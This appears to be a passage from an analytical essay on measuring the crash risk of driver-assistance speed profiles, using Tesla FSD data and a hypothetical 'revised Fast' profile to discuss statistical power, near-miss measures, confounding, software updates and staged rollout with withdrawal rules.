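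NHTSA's December 2025 letter to Tesla has a similar gap. The agency requests a list of facts about each incident and a timeline of each crash, but neither includes the speed profile. The timeline has 14 kinds of entry, such as the driver's attention and pedal inputs, but also leaves out the set speed and the detected speed limit. NHTSA asks for total miles by whether FSD was engaged and whether the owner had bought it, subscribed or had a free trial, but not by profile. Even if Tesla's logs showed that Mad Max was active in 20 incidents, NHTSA could not calculate the profile's incident rate per mile.

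The omission is understandable because the investigation concerns red lights and lanes more than speed, but a more assertive driving profile could plausibly affect how the car handles them too.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose revised Fast accounts for 4 per cent of assisted miles and has four times the crash rate of the other profiles. Relative to their rate, the fleet's rate is

0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 1.12

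The fleet average rises by only 12 per cent, which a mild winter could easily cancel out.

Analysing the profile separately solves this but leaves few miles of data. If deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rm* is about 3. So to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per 100 million miles, the manufacturer needs 300 million miles in revised Fast without a death. If revised Fast accounts for 4 per cent of the fleet's miles, the fleet has to drive 7.5 billion miles to reach that total.

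If each of the 200,000 hypothetical cars covers 5,000 assisted miles a year, the fleet drives a billion miles a year and takes seven and a half years to reach the 7.5 billion miles needed. Tesla's newer North American cars drove about 1.9 billion miles on FSD in the first ten months of 2025. At that pace, the test would still take more than three years. Even a profile with half the permitted death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing, because it must get through 300 million miles without a death.

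Crashes severe enough to set off an airbag are much more common. Suppose owners driving the invented car manually have 0.2 such crashes per million highway miles, close to the figure Tesla gives for its North American owners. At that rate, there would be 10 in 50 million miles of driving in revised Fast. The fleet needs 15 months to drive that far in it, which is still a long time to leave a dangerous setting on sale.

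### What near misses can add

Near misses can be used to measure safety sooner than crashes because they are far more common. On North American highways in 2025, Tesla counted 37,287 emergency-braking activations with FSD on, compared with 142 crashes in which airbags deployed. A manufacturer can use such events to compare the safety of driving profiles within weeks, but only if the events predict crashes.

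Tesla's published tables make it possible to check whether the two measures move together for four types of road. The upper half of the table below compares FSD with manual driving in North America. The lower half compares manual driving in Europe with manual driving in North America, so it doesn't involve FSD. All the cars have Tesla's active safety features.

| | Highways | Main through roads | Busy town streets | Local streets |
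|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD against manual: emergency braking | −73% | −80% | −81% | −84% |
| FSD against manual: airbag crashes | −45% | −69% | −50% | −40% |
| Europe against North America: emergency braking | −5% | +73% | +97% | +90% |
| Europe against North America: airbag crashes | −45% | −45% | −40% | −38% |

With FSD on, emergency braking activations and airbag crashes both fall, but the drop in activations exaggerates the improvement. Activations fall most on local streets, where airbag crashes fall least. Activation rates also fail as a way to compare safety between continents, because European drivers trigger emergency braking almost twice as often on town streets yet have 40 per cent fewer airbag crashes there. Denser streets or different braking software may explain this, but either way a lower activation rate doesn't reliably mean fewer crashes.

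A more basic weakness of hard braking as a safety measure is that it can miss dangerous driving. When the software and the driver both miss a stopped car, as in the two fatal Ford crashes, there is no hard braking to count before the collision. A system can also brake smoothly while following too closely.

For the invented car, better early signs would be the time it spends following closer than the intended gap, and takeovers in which the driver brakes when a collision is less than two seconds away. The manufacturer should use one year's near misses to predict how the next year's crashes divide between Calm and Normal, and rely on near misses to assess revised Fast only if the prediction holds. Even then, it should stop a release if the result is bad, but not treat a good result as proof of safety.

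### Why raw comparisons mislead

Even with enough crash data, a simple comparison between profiles can give the wrong answer, because people don't choose profiles at random. Suppose revised Fast is 50 per cent more dangerous than Calm in any given traffic. Suppose also that drivers spend half their Calm miles in heavy traffic but only a tenth of their revised Fast miles, because a fast profile is little use in a queue.

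| Airbag crashes per million miles | Heavy traffic | Light traffic | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Revised Fast | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.195 |

Overall, revised Fast appears 22 per cent safer. If instead the people who choose revised Fast use their phones more, as the IIHS data on speeding drivers suggest, the bias will make its design look less safe than it is.

The obvious remedy here is to make the comparison separately for heavy and light traffic. A real comparison would also match the road, hour and weather, but it can't match anything the car doesn't record. Tesla acknowledges this limitation in its own figures, which separate types of road but not traffic, weather or time of day. The company describes the figures as associations rather than proof of cause.

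Comparing each driver with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between drivers, such as age and temperament. For every crash, the manufacturer looks up which profile the same person used on the same road at the same hour a week earlier. Only drivers who used different profiles on the two occasions count towards the estimate. If 12 of them were in revised Fast when they crashed and in Calm the week before, and 4 were the other way round, the estimated risk is 12 ÷ 4 = 3 times as high in revised Fast. With so few drivers, the true figure could be from about 1 to 9. The method can't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of the driver's reason for choosing it that day, such as being late.

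Drivers who choose different profiles may also differ in other ways that affect safety, and random assignment deals with that problem. The manufacturer could deliver half of its new cars with Calm as the default and half with Normal, then compare all driving in the two groups, whatever profile people end up using. But many drivers will change the default. If the default determines the profile for only 40 per cent of drivers, the difference between the groups shrinks to 40 per cent of the real effect, and detecting it takes about six times as many miles.

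The manufacturer can invite owners to request the revised Fast profile and draw lots for who gets it first. It should not assign the profile to anyone as a random default. Owners still waiting are a fair comparison group because they wanted the profile too. Their driving also shows what people would have done without it, including driving fast manually. The main limit is that other road users have not agreed to take part, so the manufacturer needs good evidence of safety before it starts.

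Comparing whole groups of cars can make driver assistance look much less safe than counting only the miles with it switched on. NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study by Cicchino of Nissan and BMW cars. After allowing for other differences, cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Those systems date from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

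### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. In May 2026 Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the company's method, and 10 called it misleading marketing, according to the Reuters article in Carrier Management (2026).

Critics objected most to Tesla's choice of comparison. Tesla counted crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed, then compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which Senator Markey's office (2026) describes as a broader category in a letter to NHTSA. Tesla also compared its cars with all American vehicles. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, while American vehicles are 12.8, according to Reuters figures reposted by MEXC, and newer cars have more safety features regardless of who is driving.

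Tesla used similar figures in Europe. In a slide for officials, it claimed that cars on FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). Regulators in Sweden, Germany and France questioned whether American data applied to their roads, and Norway's road authority called the statistics "self-produced" (newmobility.news, 2026, *Reuters*).

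Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA in June whether it had evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the data behind them. NHTSA said it was reviewing their letter, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). electrive's *Is Tesla embellishing statistics for its FSD system?* (2026) quotes RDW telling Reuters that it relies on its own tests and analysis, not on "marketing statements or external statistics". RDW used recent Teslas for its comparison, which avoided the problem of older cars.

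Tesla's application to European regulators addresses some of the criticism by comparing cars using FSD with other Teslas by type of road. The results vary widely with the comparison chosen. On North American highways, cars using FSD had 0.118 airbag crashes per million miles. That rate is 82 per cent lower than for older Teslas without active safety features, 45 per cent lower than for newer Teslas driven manually, and the same as for newer Teslas driven manually on European highways.

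In September Tesla published crash figures for European customers. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 crashes in 102.1 million kilometres driven on FSD, compared with 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres driven manually with active safety features. Tesla summarised this as 4.1 times fewer crashes.

Part of that difference comes from where people used FSD. Highways made up 64 per cent of the FSD distance but only 45 per cent of the manual distance, and they have fewer crashes per kilometre. If manual drivers had the same mix of roads, their rate would be

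0.64 × 0.237 + 0.36 × 0.683 ≈ 0.40 crashes per million kilometres

against 0.118 with FSD. The advantage falls from 4.1 times to about 3.4. With only 12 crashes, it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 6.5, before allowing for weather, time of day or drivers who take over when conditions get difficult. In July, with less data, Tesla's figure had been 5.2.

The critics are right that the headline claim compares different kinds of crash and different ages of car. But fairer comparisons still favour FSD on most roads, so the criticism doesn't show that the system is more dangerous than manual driving.

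None of these figures is broken down by drivers' speed setting, although European customers could choose an offset of up to 50 per cent at the time. If a high offset had accounted for 4 per cent of the distance and carried four times the risk, fewer than two of the 12 crashes would have happened at that setting, too few to identify it as dangerous.

RDW's own monitoring has the same problem. In June, RDW reported that almost 40,000 Dutch cars had driven about 24 million kilometres on FSD "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define a relevant incident or mention offsets. At Tesla's later European crash rate, about three crashes would be expected over that distance, so RDW may have been counting only more serious events.

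### What an update changes in the safety case

A software update can alter thousands of cars overnight, and the safety case has to change with them. The invented car's manufacturer can work out what to redo by following the lines of the argument.

| Change | What the manufacturer has to redo |
|---|---|
| Add revised Fast | The guard's limits (5), braking (7 and 9), monitoring and driver response (10 and 11), lane changes (12) and changes of profile (13) |
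| Shorten Normal's gap to 1.4 s | Hard braking ahead (9) and changes of profile (13) |
| Allow longer glances in Normal | Monitoring and driver response (10 and 11) and changes of profile (13) |
| Retrain the driving network | Braking (7 and 9), lane changes (12), and speed-limit detection (6) if the network reads signs |
| Lower the highest offset | A check that the guard enforces the new limit (5) |

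Every change except the one in the last row also requires rechecking which profile is worst for each hazard and whether line 3 still holds. The last row covers updates like Tesla's European one in November 2026. In its letter, NHTSA similarly requires Tesla to give its assessment of the safety implications of each relevant software change, with supporting evidence.

Updates also split the crash data among versions. If the manufacturer releases a new version every month, drivers cover about 3.3 million miles in revised Fast with each version. At the manual crash rate, that would produce less than one airbag crash per version, which is too little data to assess any version on its own.

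The manufacturer can combine crash counts from different versions if they drive alike. Before each release, it can replay the same few thousand recorded traffic scenes with the old and new software. If the average gap changes by less than 0.05 seconds and the car spends no more time at gaps below 1.2 seconds, the crash count continues. Otherwise it restarts from zero. The manufacturer should always compare the new software with the version in the original safety case. If it compared each version with the previous one, ten reductions of 0.04 seconds could each pass and together shorten the gap by 0.4 seconds.

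### Releasing revised Fast in stages

Suppose 20,000 owners ask for revised Fast and each would drive 2,000 miles a year in it. The manufacturer first gives it to 500 of them, chosen at random, for a month. They cover about 83,000 miles, enough to check the speeds and gaps the cars keep in traffic and whether drivers tolerate the alerts. Then 5,000 owners use it for three months and cover 2.5 million miles. At the manual rate, this stage would produce only half an airbag crash on average, so the decision to continue has to be based on measured behaviour and near misses. If nothing goes wrong, everyone who asked gets the profile.

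The manufacturer should fix its withdrawal rules before the first car gets the update and file them with the approval authority, if there is one. Otherwise, it can set the threshold just above whatever number it finds. In the Netherlands, RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly and can impose measures, but it has not said what finding would lead it to do so.

| When | Finding in revised Fast | Action |
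|---|---|---|
| Any time | The car exceeds the guard's speed cap, or the guard accepts a planned gap under 1.2 s | Disable the profile in every car, and check Calm and Normal |
| Any time | The profile runs while emergency braking is unavailable | Disable the profile in every car |
| Any time | A death or serious injury that Normal would probably have prevented | Suspend the profile and investigate |
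| After 2.5 million miles | More than 100 emergency-braking activations | Stop the rollout |
| After 50 million miles | 16 or more airbag crashes | Withdraw the profile |
| After 100 million miles | 13 or more airbag crashes | Withdraw the profile |

One confirmed case is enough for the first two rows (lines 5 and 8). For the third, engineers replay the recorded crash in a simulator using the Normal setting's speed and gap. One death provides almost no information about a rate, but it can show how a setting causes harm.

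The limit of 100 activations assumes that Normal has 30 per million miles, which makes 75 the expected count. A profile no worse than Normal would exceed 100 well under 1 per cent of the time, and one with a rate 50 per cent higher than Normal's would exceed it almost 90 per cent of the time. Activations may cluster in bad weather, which would make false alarms somewhat more common.

The last two rows compare revised Fast with manual driving. After 50 million miles, 10 airbag crashes would be expected at the manual rate. Sixteen or more with revised Fast would be strong evidence that the profile is worse, and four or fewer would be good evidence that it is better. If there are 5 to 15, the manufacturer waits for more data. After 100 million miles, when 20 crashes would be expected, the manufacturer has to decide. The limit is then stricter than "no worse than manual" because the claim in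 line 3 is that the profile is safer. Thirteen or more crashes would not support that claim with 95 per cent confidence.

Under these rules, a profile with half the manual crash rate passes about 81 per cent of the time, and one with the same rate as manual driving passes about 6 per cent. In the power model, revised Fast had a slightly higher risk of fatal crashes than manual driving when only speed was considered. If airbag crashes followed the same pattern, the profile would almost certainly fail. The manufacturer should therefore start the release only if it has good reason to expect a much lower rate, such as simulator trials showing that stricter monitoring prevents many crashes.

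There are only two crash checks because frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the manufacturer tested each month's crashes separately, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, a harmless profile would have a 46 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year.

If the order to withdraw a profile arrives while the car is moving, the car should finish the drive under Calm's speed and gap, easing into them as it does after repeated inattention. Once the car is parked, the screen should explain why the profile was withdrawn. The manufacturer should keep counting crashes among drivers who lost the profile, including crashes during manual driving, because some of these drivers may now drive faster without the system than they did with it.
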